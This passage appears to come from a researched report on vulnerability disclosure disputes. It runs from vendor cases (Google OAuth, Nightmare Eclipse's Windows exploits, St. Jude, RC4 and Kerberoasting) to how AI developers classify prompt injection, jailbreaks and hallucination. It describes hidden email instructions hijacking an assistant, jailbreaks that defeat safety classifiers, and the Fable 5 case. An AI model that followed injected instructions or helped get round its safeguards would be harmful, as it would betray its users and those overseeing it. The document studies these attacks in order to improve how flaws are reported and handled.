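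Google then partly reversed its position. It told SecurityWeek (*Google OAuth Flaw Leads to Account Takeover When Domain Ownership Changes*) that no fix was necessary because it already sends a third fact called "sub", an identifier unique to each Google account. A service that checked it would notice that the re-created account was a different one. Ayrey had anticipated this answer. A staff engineer at a large technology company had told him that the identifier changed in about 0.04% of logins, or hundreds of users a week at that company. Google replied that it had no evidence that the identifier changed.

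Google is in the best position to know whether the identifier is stable. Ayrey's evidence that it isn't is a figure from one unnamed engineer. Even if the figure is right, a service could ask the few users whose identifier changes for further proof of identity, so his claim that services cannot protect themselves without Google's help seems too strong. Google also argued that failed startups should have closed their accounts properly. That is good advice for the startups, but the tax documents and private messages belong to former employees, who lost control of their accounts when they left.

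Because of the talk, Google reconsidered Ayrey's report and paid him a small amount. It also updated its documentation to tell developers never to identify people by email address. By its own later account, Google did not add the new identifiers he had asked for. Anyone who read his findings also learned that more than 100,000 domains of failed startups were for sale. His estimate of 10 million exposed accounts is much rougher, because he assumed that each startup had ten employees and that each employee used ten services.

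### Nightmare Eclipse

A researcher calling himself Nightmare Eclipse went much further in 2026 by publishing working attack code for Windows flaws that Microsoft had not patched. He released the first exploit, BlueHammer, on April 2 and had released six by late May. The first three, BlueHammer, RedSun and UnDefend, target Microsoft's Defender antivirus software, as CPO Magazine's *Microsoft Doubles Down on Opposition to Public Disclosure* explains. Attackers exploited three of the six flaws before Microsoft patched them, according to CyberScoop's *Nightmare Eclipse incident shows the researcher-vendor fights may never fully go away*.

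If the aim was to make Microsoft act, publication worked. In *A shared responsibility* (2026), Microsoft wrote that its security teams had been "working around the clock" on the six flaws, and it soon patched most of them. But some patches took a while, and attackers exploited flaws in the meantime. The researcher also tended to publish within hours of Microsoft's monthly update, when customers had the longest wait for the next one.

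The two sides disagree about what happened before the release. According to CPO Magazine, the researcher says he tried to contact Microsoft privately, but it ignored his tickets and emails, failed to pay or credit him for some of his reports, and deleted the account he used to submit them. Microsoft says the details "were not shared with Microsoft prior to release". Its spokesperson told CPO Magazine that the company does not remove such accounts and could not tell which one the researcher meant, although SecurityWeek reported the account's closure as fact.

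Only the researcher and Microsoft have seen the messages. Both could be telling the truth if the researcher wrote to complain about earlier reports and never sent details of the new flaws. But Simpson (2026), in *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure*, writes that the researcher claimed to have sent Microsoft both the flaws and the attack code before publishing them. If the researcher did claim this, the two accounts can't both be true.

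Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security, defended Nightmare Eclipse's right to publish. He "still broke no rule and violated no duty", she told CyberScoop. In her view, researchers may report a flaw, keep it to themselves, sell it or publish it, as long as they don't use it to attack or extort anyone. She holds that the vendor wrote the faulty code and is responsible for the risk, and that it should treat a private report as a gift and not count on getting one.

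Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise, called the researcher "extremely petty". He argued that people can't present a report as a kindness and then be angry when nobody pays for it, and that careless disclosure harms victims and the staff who deal with the attacks. He also thought Microsoft had made matters worse by threatening legal action.

Moussouris is mostly talking about what researchers are allowed to do, and Morris about who gets hurt, so both can be right. But Moussouris also says that public disclosure is better than no disclosure, which is true if attackers already have the flaw or are about to find it. Attackers began using some of these flaws almost immediately after the researcher released the code, which suggests that the code helped them. He could have described the flaws in general terms and withheld the code, which would have warned customers while giving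 attackers less help.

AI makes this calculation harder. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told CPO Magazine that the traditional 90 days of silence were "designed for a slower world". If AI tools can find the same flaw within days, a researcher's silence protects people for less time. That is a good argument for shorter deadlines, but not for publishing without warning the vendor.

#### The grievance behind the exploits

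In September 2026 the researcher identified himself as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former member of Microsoft's MSRC. *Windows Zero-Days* (Burnel, 2026) summarises his account. He says Microsoft told him in September 2024 that he was being dismissed for sharing information about a vulnerability with outsiders, but never told him which vulnerability or when he had shared it. He turned down a settlement and sued in a Cologne labour court, which upheld the dismissal after about two years. He says the case cost him more than $200,000. Microsoft had not publicly responded when Burnel wrote, so this is only Naceri's account.

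"They fired me for no reason, it was never about the bounties," Naceri wrote. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier complaint, quoted by Notebookcheck, that he had received "zero pennies" for his reports. But Moussouris had guessed before Naceri gave his name that the underlying grievance was "personal and specific". If that grievance was his dismissal, better handling of his reports might not have stopped him.

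It also makes the case a poor guide to what publication can achieve in an ordinary dispute over a refused report. Publication can push a vendor to patch a flaw because the vendor is able to patch it and its customers want the patch. It is much less likely to win compensation for a lost job, and a campaign with that aim has no obvious end. *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity* (Kovacs, 2026) reported another release that same month. In early September, Nightmare Eclipse had also published attacks on products from CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Avast, although those companies had no apparent part in his quarrel (Arghire, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits*). He was still releasing exploits in November, according to Arghire's *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'* (2026).

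### When the vendor pushes back

Vendors can apply pressure too. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, banned the researcher's account on May 23. Four days later, Microsoft wrote that its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers "and those that enable their criminal activity". That sentence did not name him, but Microsoft had just condemned his disclosures, and many researchers took the statement as a threat. Kevin Beaumont, the researcher who named Follina and once worked for Microsoft, recalled that Microsoft had hired SandboxEscaper, who had also published attack code without warning.

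Microsoft later said that it did not intend to act against people for doing or publishing security research, and that it would work with law enforcement only when somebody broke the law and harmed customers. Simpson, a former federal prosecutor, thinks it should have said so from the start.

A threat like this may discourage people who would have reported privately. Simpson cites a survey by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration in which 60% of researchers named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. The survey is about ten years old, and the 60% figure reflects what researchers said they might do, not what they had done. The survey also found that 92% had used some form of coordinated disclosure. Most did not expect money, but 70% expected regular updates, and those who published instead had often done so after they stopped hearing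 from the vendor. Replying to researchers could therefore help a vendor avoid unexpected publication.

Around the same time, the researcher Ammar Askar said that a previous experience with MSRC had been so bad that Askar would publish any future flaws in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, without reporting them privately first. Askar then published one that let attackers steal GitHub credentials. This happened without any legal threat. Researchers who find private reporting useless can stop using it, which in this case exposed VS Code's users.

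A reporting platform can also penalise a vendor for attacking researchers. In 2020 Voatz, which made a mobile voting app, rejected the findings of researchers at MIT and withdrew legal protections for outside researchers. Some of those involved said Voatz had also reported one of the researchers to the FBI. HackerOne removed Voatz from its platform. HackerOne could do little more than that, and the removal left one fewer channel for reporting flaws that might affect Voatz's users.

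### St. Jude's heart devices

Regulators have powers that researchers lack. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can inspect a medical device maker, send it a formal warning and, in serious cases, order a recall. It can also examine a disputed flaw without either side's permission.

In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters announced that pacemakers, defibrillators and home transmitters from St. Jude Medical were dangerously easy to hack. The security company MedSec had done the research. Muddy Waters had bet that St. Jude's share price would fall, and MedSec was to share in any profit. They went public without first giving St. Jude a chance to fix anything. St. Jude denied the claims and sued both companies. Patients faced the same problem as customers in "working as designed" disputes, even though St. Jude did not make that argument. St. Jude and its accusers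 knew the most about the flaws, and both sides had money at stake.

Researchers at the University of Michigan soon questioned part of the evidence. Muddy Waters had presented error messages as signs that an attack had crashed an implant. The Michigan team got the same messages from a working device that wasn't connected to a heart. They concluded that this demonstration did not show what Muddy Waters said it did, but they did not conclude that St. Jude's devices were secure.

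In January 2017 the FDA confirmed that the home transmitter had vulnerabilities that an intruder could use to reach a patient's implant and drain its battery or make it deliver the wrong pacing or shocks. St. Jude released a software update for the transmitter at the same time. The FDA knew of no patients harmed this way and advised that the benefits of the devices outweighed the risk. The confirmation did not validate the demonstration that the Michigan team had criticized, since a product can be vulnerable even if one demonstration against it is poor.

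In August 2017 the FDA approved an update for the pacemakers themselves, about 465,000 of which were in use in the United States. Patients had to visit a clinic to receive it, and there was a very small chance that it would make the device malfunction, so a doctor and a patient could reasonably decide against it. The risk of a fix causing harm is one of the better arguments for "won't fix", although here the patient, who bore that risk, made the decision instead of the vendor.

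### Senator Wyden and RC4

No agency approves Windows before Microsoft sells it, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025, US Senator Wyden (2025) asked the FTC to investigate Microsoft for "gross cybersecurity negligence". He objected that Windows networks by default still accepted RC4, an encryption method from the 1980s, although a much stronger one was available.

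RC4 matters because of a technique called Kerberoasting. On a company's network, a central server issues encrypted tickets that let people use particular services. An attacker who controls any computer on the network can request a ticket and work offline to find the password of the account that runs the service. RC4's weak encryption makes this quicker. Some of these accounts have administrator powers. Long passwords defeat the attack, but Windows didn't require them for such accounts.

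Wyden's main example was Ascension, a large US hospital group. In February 2024 a contractor clicked on a malicious search result. The attackers used Kerberoasting to reach privileged accounts, spread ransomware to thousands of computers and stole the data of 5.6 million patients. Wyden argued that Microsoft chooses the defaults and that most organisations never change them. This is also the strongest argument against the vendors of Smart Install and Rails.

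Microsoft replied that RC4 made up less than 0.1% of its traffic but that disabling it completely "would break many customer systems", according to CyberScoop's *Wyden calls on FTC to investigate Microsoft for ‘gross cybersecurity negligence’*. Compatibility is a real constraint, since a hospital may have old equipment that cannot log in any other way. But the 0.1% figure is a poor measure of the danger, because an attacker needs only a ticket or two. If anything, such low use suggests that most customers could have done without RC4 for years.

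The order of events makes it hard to say how much the letter achieved.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 29, 2024 | Wyden's staff urge Microsoft to warn customers about Kerberoasting |
| October 11, 2024 | Microsoft publishes advice and says a future update will disable RC4 |
| September 10, 2025 | Wyden writes to the FTC, noting that the update has not appeared |
| December 3, 2025 | Microsoft says it will change the default by mid-2026 |
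| January 13, 2026 | Updates start warning administrators about systems that depend on RC4 |
| April 14, 2026 | Updates change the default to the stronger method, with a temporary way back |
| July 2026 | Scheduled removal of the temporary way back |

Microsoft had promised the change eleven months before the letter, so the letter can't have prompted the decision. The earlier private conversation with Wyden's staff is more likely to have done so, because Wyden says Microsoft published its advice in response. The letter may have sped up the change. When Microsoft responded to it, the company gave CyberScoop a date of the first quarter of 2026, though it may already have had that date in mind. None of this required an FTC order. A senator's questions take up Microsoft's staff time and bring bad publicity, and a request to the FTC adds the possibility of an investigation.

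Microsoft also now describes the use of weak encryption for these tickets as a vulnerability, CVE-2026-20833, in its instructions for administrators, *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* (2026). Previously, it had for years only discouraged customers from using this default. Security teams now have a record they can look up and track.

Administrators can still enable RC4 for particular accounts, and networks where they had already chosen it explicitly keep that setting. Microsoft strongly advises against this, and in *Beyond RC4 for Windows authentication* (2025) it asked customers with devices that still need RC4 to write in and describe them. It also warned that some other companies' devices might fail to log in after the April update, and that the January warnings would not identify all of them. The staged updates gave customers three months to find most of these problems, but they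 also left the old default in place for three more months on any network whose administrators didn't act early.

### Intel in court

Customers can also sue a vendor for compensation. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in Intel processors. Spectre also affected processors from other makers. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and starts running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves traces that a malicious program can use to work out data it should not be able to read, such as passwords.

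Intel described its processors as operating as designed. This was accurate in a narrow sense, because the hardware worked correctly and Intel had built in the guessing deliberately. But Intel had not intended the guessing to let one program read another's secrets, and keeping programs separate is one of the most basic protections a computer provides. Intel still released updates, as did the makers of operating systems, and some of these slowed computers down.

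Consumers sued, saying the chips they had bought were either insecure or slower than advertised. The courts combined many of the cases before a federal judge in Oregon, who threw out the claims in stages and dismissed the case in 2022. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023, more than five years after the litigation began.

Their case was largely about what Intel knew and should have told buyers. The result suggests that buyers will find it hard to recover money for a design flaw the vendor didn't know about when it sold the product, but it doesn't establish that "operating as designed" is a good answer to a vulnerability report. A researcher whose report was refused could strengthen such a case, because the report would be evidence that the vendor knew. But a lawsuit is far too slow to protect anyone from attacks, and the updates for Spectre and Meltdown were years old by the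 time of the final ruling.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes duties without anyone having to win a case first. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in such a product that a cyber threat can exploit. That definition doesn't mention the engineers' intention or the vendor's own list of security boundaries.

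Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect the security of their products. For an exploited vulnerability, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves. These duties apply to products already on the market as well as new ones.

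A manufacturer with reliable evidence that somebody has exploited a weakness in its product without the system owner's permission must report this, even if it considers the behaviour to be by design and plans no fix. The Follina report, which came with a sample from an attack, would probably have started the 24-hour reporting period.

A manufacturer can still argue that there is no weakness to report. If a criminal steals a PostgreSQL superuser's password and uses COPY PROGRAM to run software on the server, the criminal has exploited the password, and the database has done what its owner would expect for anyone holding it. Smart Install, however, let strangers reconfigure a switch without any password, and it is hard to see how that could not be a "susceptibility", whatever Cisco called it. The before-and-after test would help distinguish such cases, but the manufacturer makes the first judgement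 under the law. The reporting duty is less than three months old, so authorities have had little time to challenge those judgements.

The duty also doesn't help a researcher if nobody has yet exploited the flaw that the vendor refuses to fix. That should change to some extent in December 2027, when most of the law, including its penalties, begins to apply. Manufacturers will then have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, give them secure default settings and deal with new vulnerabilities without delay. A company in Anyscale's position would have to justify an optional login as a secure default instead of only explaining it in the documentation. The law mostly doesn't cover cloud services that aren't part of a product, so it probably wouldn't have helped in the dispute over Azure Backup for AKS.

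Security experts objected to the reporting rule while lawmakers were drafting it, because it gives governments early notice of flaws that have no patch. An intelligence agency might use that information, or someone might steal it. The objection has some force, but attackers already know about any flaw a manufacturer has to report, and customers who hear about it promptly can try to protect themselves.

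## What AI developers accept as a reportable flaw

AI developers have started writing their own vulnerability policies. Their models can give dangerous or false answers while all the software around them works correctly, a difficulty Microsoft did not have with Windows. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, learns its behaviour from examples, so no engineer writes the rule behind a particular answer.

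Researchers report several kinds of problems with AI models. In a prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows them. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt that defeats the model's safety training, or the filters around it, to get something the developer wanted it to refuse. People also report harmful output, such as abuse or instructions for a crime, and false output, which developers often call hallucination.

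Most developers sort these reports by whether there is an attacker and a victim. If a stranger's hidden text makes an assistant send him the user's files, the security team can treat it like any other data theft. If the model invents a court case, nobody has attacked anyone, so the report goes to a feedback form or a safety team. Jailbreak reports usually go there too. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This is the argument about existing access again, since the person typing the prompt already controls the conversation and does not reach anyone else's data.

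Developers also argue that they cannot repair a model the way they repair code. OpenAI told researchers that model issues did not suit a bug bounty because "they are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". An engineer can add a missing permission check and test it, but to change what a model says, the developer may have to retrain it or filter its answers, which can leave some versions of the problem in place and make the model refuse harmless requests. This difficulty is a better reason to mark a report "won't fix" than to deny that there is a flaw.

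### Four sets of rules

In its first criteria for AI reports, Google (2023) used something close to the before-and-after test. It excluded harmful uses of an AI product that were "already possible with other tools", such as getting an answer that anyone could find online. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI reports until they got a separate programme in October 2025, cont​ain the same exclusion. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* presents the separate programme as a way to make the scope and rewards clearer. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes two Google managers admitting that the earlier scope "wasn't always clear".

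Google now excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend) from its AI bug bounty programme, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google says a reward programme is the wrong way to deal with content problems and asks people to use the feedback tools inside each product. However, it still accepts some prompt injections. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that Google divides prompt attacks into four categories and excludes only content violations. A researcher's report is therefore more likely to be accepted if it shows how an injection affects a victim, not just that it works.

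Microsoft rates AI flaws with a separate bug bar. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote an early supplement to the company's ordinary bug bar, and *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* announced the separate document in August 2023. In the current edition, which is undated, Microsoft rates a prompt injection Critical if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user, without anyone having to click. If a click is needed, the rating is Important. Microsoft closed the case on the Windows search flaw because the attack needed a click. If it applies its usual Windows threshold here, it would not close a prompt injection case for that reason. Microsoft does not count extracting a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) as a vulnerability.

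Reports of harmful content go to the same Microsoft team but get no severity rating. The team decides only whether a report is in scope, considering how detailed the answer was and whether the information was already available. Microsoft lists ten categories it will examine, from hate speech to help with chemical weapons. It cannot accept reports of child sexual abuse material, and directs people to the reporting tools in its products. The category for false information covers content "created with the intent to deceive", so an ordinary hallucination does not seem to qualify. Microsoft pays for flaws in Copilot, its AI assistant, through a separate bounty. Piao and colleagues found that Microsoft had revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor, mainly to adjust how it evaluates and pays for reports.

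OpenAI has two public bounties. The security bounty covers ordinary vulnerabilities, such as a way to use data or features without permission. On March 25, 2026, OpenAI added a safety bounty for problems that can cause real harm but don't meet the criteria for a vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). SecurityWeek reports that it pays up to $7,500. Staff can move reports between the two, so a report should not be rejected just because the researcher chose the wrong one.

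OpenAI's safety bounty accepts a prompt injection if it hijacks a victim's agent, an AI system that takes actions for its user, and makes the agent do something harmful or leak sensitive data. The attack must work at least half the time, because a model may respond differently to the same text on each attempt and OpenAI's engineers need to be able to reproduce the behaviour. Such a threshold would be odd for most software flaws. It is also demanding, since an attack that works only 5% of the time could still be very useful to someone who can email it to ten thousand people.

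OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its safety bounty, such as getting a model to use rude language or repeat what a search engine would easily find. It may make exceptions for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A harmful behaviour that nobody knows how to correct is therefore less likely to qualify than a milder one with an obvious fix.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, limits its public bounty to its infrastructure and code. In the policy dated May 7, 2026, it excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and asks people to email safety concerns to a dedicated address. It may also pay $100, at its discretion, for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. This payment is an unusual answer to disputes over behaviour that works as designed but surprises people, because the researcher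 can be paid even if the vendor changes only the documentation.

| Developer and date of rules | Prompt injection | Jailbreak | Harmful output | False output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2025 | Accepted for its effect on a victim | Product feedback | Separate channels for content | Product feedback |
| Microsoft, undated | Critical or Important if it steals data or misuses a user's privileges | Judged by the content it produces | Ten categories, with no severity rating | Only if meant to deceive |
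| OpenAI, March 2026 | Safety bounty, if it works at least half the time | Occasional private programmes | Case by case, if it leads directly to harm | Excluded |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Not named in the policy | Email address and special programmes | Email address | Excluded |

### One wrong account number

Under these distinctions, the same answer from a model can be a reportable flaw in one case and not in another. Suppose a company uses an AI assistant that reads its email. An employee asks for the bank account number on a supplier's invoice, the assistant gives a wrong number, and the employee sends the money to that account.

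If the model made up the account number, the error is a hallucination. The company has lost money, but there is no attacker, and none of the four developers would normally treat the report as a vulnerability. If a fraudster had instead emailed the company hidden text telling the assistant to give his account number, the employee would see the same sort of answer, but the cause would be a prompt injection, with an attacker and a victim.

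Even then, the fraudster has not stolen any data or made the assistant use the employee's privileges, because the employee made the payment. Under Microsoft's bug bar, he has only influenced the output, which does not meet the description of a Critical or Important flaw. OpenAI would have to decide whether giving a wrong answer counts as a harmful action by an agent. If the assistant could pay invoices itself, the company would lose the same amount, but the hidden text would trigger the payment without a click. The flaw would then be Critical under Microsoft's rules and, if it worked often enough, clearly in scope for OpenAI.

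Rating the second version as worse is sensible, since no person can notice the mistake before it takes effect. But an employee who asks an assistant to look up a number is unlikely to check it, so the extra step protects the company less than one would expect from the difference in rating. The example also shows why evidence matters so much in AI reports. A screenshot of the wrong number fits both explanations, and a busy screener will probably choose hallucination unless the reporter includes the email and shows that removing it changes the answer.

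### Jailbreaks that developers pay for

A jailbreak can harm people outside the user's own session, even if the only data it affects is the user's. For example, a jailbroken model could help someone make a biological weapon that endangers people who never used the model. Developers accept this in practice by paying for some of the jailbreaks that their main programmes exclude.

In August 2024 Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for new "universal" jailbreaks, ones that work across many topics, in areas such as chemical and biological weapons. It raised the maximum to $25,000 for a later programme that tested unreleased safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for a single prompt that would get ChatGPT's agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The narrow subjects and invitations reasonably keep out reports about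 rude language, but someone who finds a serious jailbreak between campaigns may have only an email address to send it to and no promise of payment.

Anthropic took its newest public model offline in June 2026 because of a dispute over one jailbreak. It had released the model, Claude Fable 5, on June 9 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous hacking help. Researchers at Amazon still got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30.

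Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) responds to the Amazon report by arguing that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The security expert Alex Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved, also thought the findings did not look unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). But CNAS (2026), a US think tank, wrote on June 26 that the severity was still contested, and that the government had acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak.

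Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledged that the change would also block harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Like the KeePass project, it changed its product without agreeing that the report described a serious flaw, although KeePass was not under a government order.

#### A severity scale for jailbreaks

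The two sides had no common way to rate the jailbreak, because AI developers have no equivalent of CVSS. In July Anthropic published a draft 0-to-4 scale for jailbreaks related to hacking. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. If the attacker gains no new capability, the rating is 0 regardless of the other factors. Anthropic can raise the calculated rating if it seems too low, but cannot lower it. It also opened a HackerOne programme for such jailbreaks in Fable 5.

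Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that made a model find it that month, before any other tool could, would have rated as serious. A jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell today rates 0 because every scanner already detects it.

Measuring how much a model adds to what attackers can already get is the right way to judge a single report, but it works less well as a rule for the whole industry. If each developer compares its model with its competitors' models, each can dismiss a dangerous capability because the others provide it too, and the developer with the weakest safeguards sets the standard for everyone. A government might reasonably care about the total help available to attackers, even when no single model adds much.

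### The DEF CON experiment

A developer could avoid some of these arguments by stating what its model is supposed to do and accepting reports that it does something else. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers tried this at DEF CON 32, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, in August 2024. Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a component that filters harmful requests and answers. The organisers defined a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design, which they set out in a document called a model card. They deliberately included claims that no model could live up to, so that participants would have plenty to attack.

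Over two days, 495 people took part and filed 200 reports. A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged whether each report was important, had enough evidence and showed a conflict with the model card. Volunteers helped participants argue their cases. The panel paid $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

Participants and judges disagreed mainly about what evidence a report needed. Hackers usually prove a vulnerability with one working attack, and many of them submitted a single prompt that had produced a harmful answer. The judges expected any language model to fail occasionally, so they wanted proof of a systematic failure and sent most reports back at the first stage. After complaints, they began to pay $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for systematic failures. Participants then produced so many single-prompt jailbreaks that at the end of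 the first day the judges stopped accepting them for the $50 award.

One security engineer objected to the original standard and then to the change. With the panel's help, he learned to show broader failures and earned $2,350, including two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

The panel's standard makes sense for a claim about how often a filter works, because one failure cannot disprove such a claim. It would be a poor standard for prompt injection, because an attacker needs only one reliable way to steal a user's files.

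The judges also found it hard to say which answers were harmful, because the same information may be fine for one user and dangerous for another, and something illegal in one country may be ordinary in another. While reading reports, the judges discovered that the organisers had connected the WildGuard filter to OLMo more permissively than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system sent the request to OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. Participants could not see this. McGregor and colleagues conclude that developers should document the whole system people use, because a model's safety depends on the parts around it.

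#### Fixing the document

Another participant, with a background in policy research, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. According to the model card, OLMo supported all common uses of language models, which could include legal advice. The panel accepted the report and changed the card to exclude legal advice. The Allen Institute had already excluded it in another document that participants had not seen.

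McGregor and colleagues argue that nobody can show that a model violates its developer's intent unless that intent has been stated. They also see a weakness in making broad claims and withdrawing them one by one as people find problems. A developer could instead list the uses it has found to be safe and treat everything else as unsupported. They suspect the best answer combines the two approaches, and they advise developers to exclude any use if they have no experts to judge reports about it.

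They expect the revised card to make harm from legal advice much less likely among "responsible users". That may be true of companies that read a model card before building a product. But the card probably would not have helped the lawyers in the cited cases, who submitted invented precedents to courts without checking them. The panel resolved the report without changing the model's behavior, much as Google might resolve a complaint about Config Connector with a clearer warning.

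If developers have to pay whenever a model contradicts its documentation, they also have a reason to promise less. The organisers at DEF CON could make extravagant claims because they wanted people to disprove them. A company selling a model would want claims broad enough to attract customers and vague enough to defend. Documented intent therefore works best as a test when someone other than the vendor can also consider what users would reasonably expect, as the CVE Program does by referring to implicit security policies.

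The plan behind the exercise, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), proposed that a person whose report the vendor rejects could appeal to an outside panel of adjudicators. If the vendor claimed that the examples were unrepresentative, the panel could ask the vendor for supporting data. At DEF CON, the judges came from the developer and its safety partner, so the exercise did little to test independent appeal.

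### Surveys of vendors' policies

In March 2025, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues asked developers to accept reports of a broad range of flaws and to protect well-meaning researchers from legal action, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The paper's 34 authors included specialists in AI, law and security, according to *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025).

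Piao and colleagues examined how 264 companies that sell AI products were handling vulnerability reports as of that summer. Only 48 mentioned AI problems in their policies. The researchers classed 46 companies as proactive, because they explained how to report AI flaws, and 115 as silent on the subject. They classed the other 103 as restrictive, but only seven of those had explicitly refused AI reports, and the other 96 had no public way to report a vulnerability. Silence does not necessarily mean refusal either. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had patched a prompt injection although its policy did not mention AI.

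The policies that did name particular AI problems treated them very differently.

| Problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small and cover only companies that had thought about AI enough to mention it. They are consistent with the division between attacks on a victim and problems of behaviour. Vendors also readily accept reports of model copying, in which the vendors are the victims.

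Piao and colleagues also counted the reasons vendors gave for exclusions. The most common was that the report showed too little impact (eight instances), followed by the behaviour being expected (seven) and the risk being low enough to accept (four). These are common reasons for refusing any vulnerability report. Only five exclusions were for problems that nobody could reproduce reliably, and two were for problems that the vendor could not patch. The special nature of AI models therefore explains fewer of the exclusions than developers' public arguments might suggest.

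There is a good argument for keeping some of these exclusions. Piao and colleagues point out that a spell-checker will correct the spelling in an abusive letter, and nobody reports that as a bug. If every objectionable sentence from a model counted as a vulnerability, security teams would have no time to deal with data theft. But people expect far more of a chatbot than of a spell-checker, partly because its developer trains it to refuse certain requests and advertises that it does.

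The problems that vendors want reported also differ from the harms that people notice. Piao and colleagues matched 319 recorded AI incidents to the vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%, while vendors' policies concentrate on technical attacks. Many people with a complaint about an AI product would therefore find that the vendor's main reporting programme does not cover it. The incidents come largely from news reports, which favour visible failures and miss quiet thefts of data, so they cannot show which problems do the most damage.

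#### One form for several recipients

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025 and compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many AI researchers did not know that these channels existed. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. One had 53 fields and another had seven. Most did not collect details that developers said they needed, such as the model version and whether the reporter had used a website or another company's product.

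A flaw in one model may also affect others, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to their competitors. A researcher who wants to warn every developer has to find each company's reporting channel, check whether the flaw is in scope, and describe it again.

FLARE-AI is a shared reporting form built to reduce this work. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to submit as evidence. The form directs people with such material to the proper authorities. Other reporters can complete as few as six fields and choose which developers, databases and coordinators receive the result. They can report any violation of an explicit or implicit policy, including safety problems that have no attacker, so unlike the DEF CON exercise,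 the form does not depend on documented intent.

Longpre and colleagues changed confusing terms after security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI with real flaws they had already found. They have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or quicker repairs. Developers also still decide which flaws are in scope, so using FLARE-AI does not make OpenAI or Google more likely to pay for a jailbreak that their bounty programs exclude.

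## Disputes over AI agents and the tools they run

Most AI developers accept a report if it shows that an attacker used their product to steal a user's data. When the product is an AI agent, people can still disagree about whether the user, the tools or the model should have stopped the attacker. The user has to click before the agent acts, the tools can have narrow permissions, and the model may recognise a suspicious instruction and ignore it. Vendors have relied on each of these safeguards when refusing reports, and customers did not always know beforehand that the vendor was relying on it.

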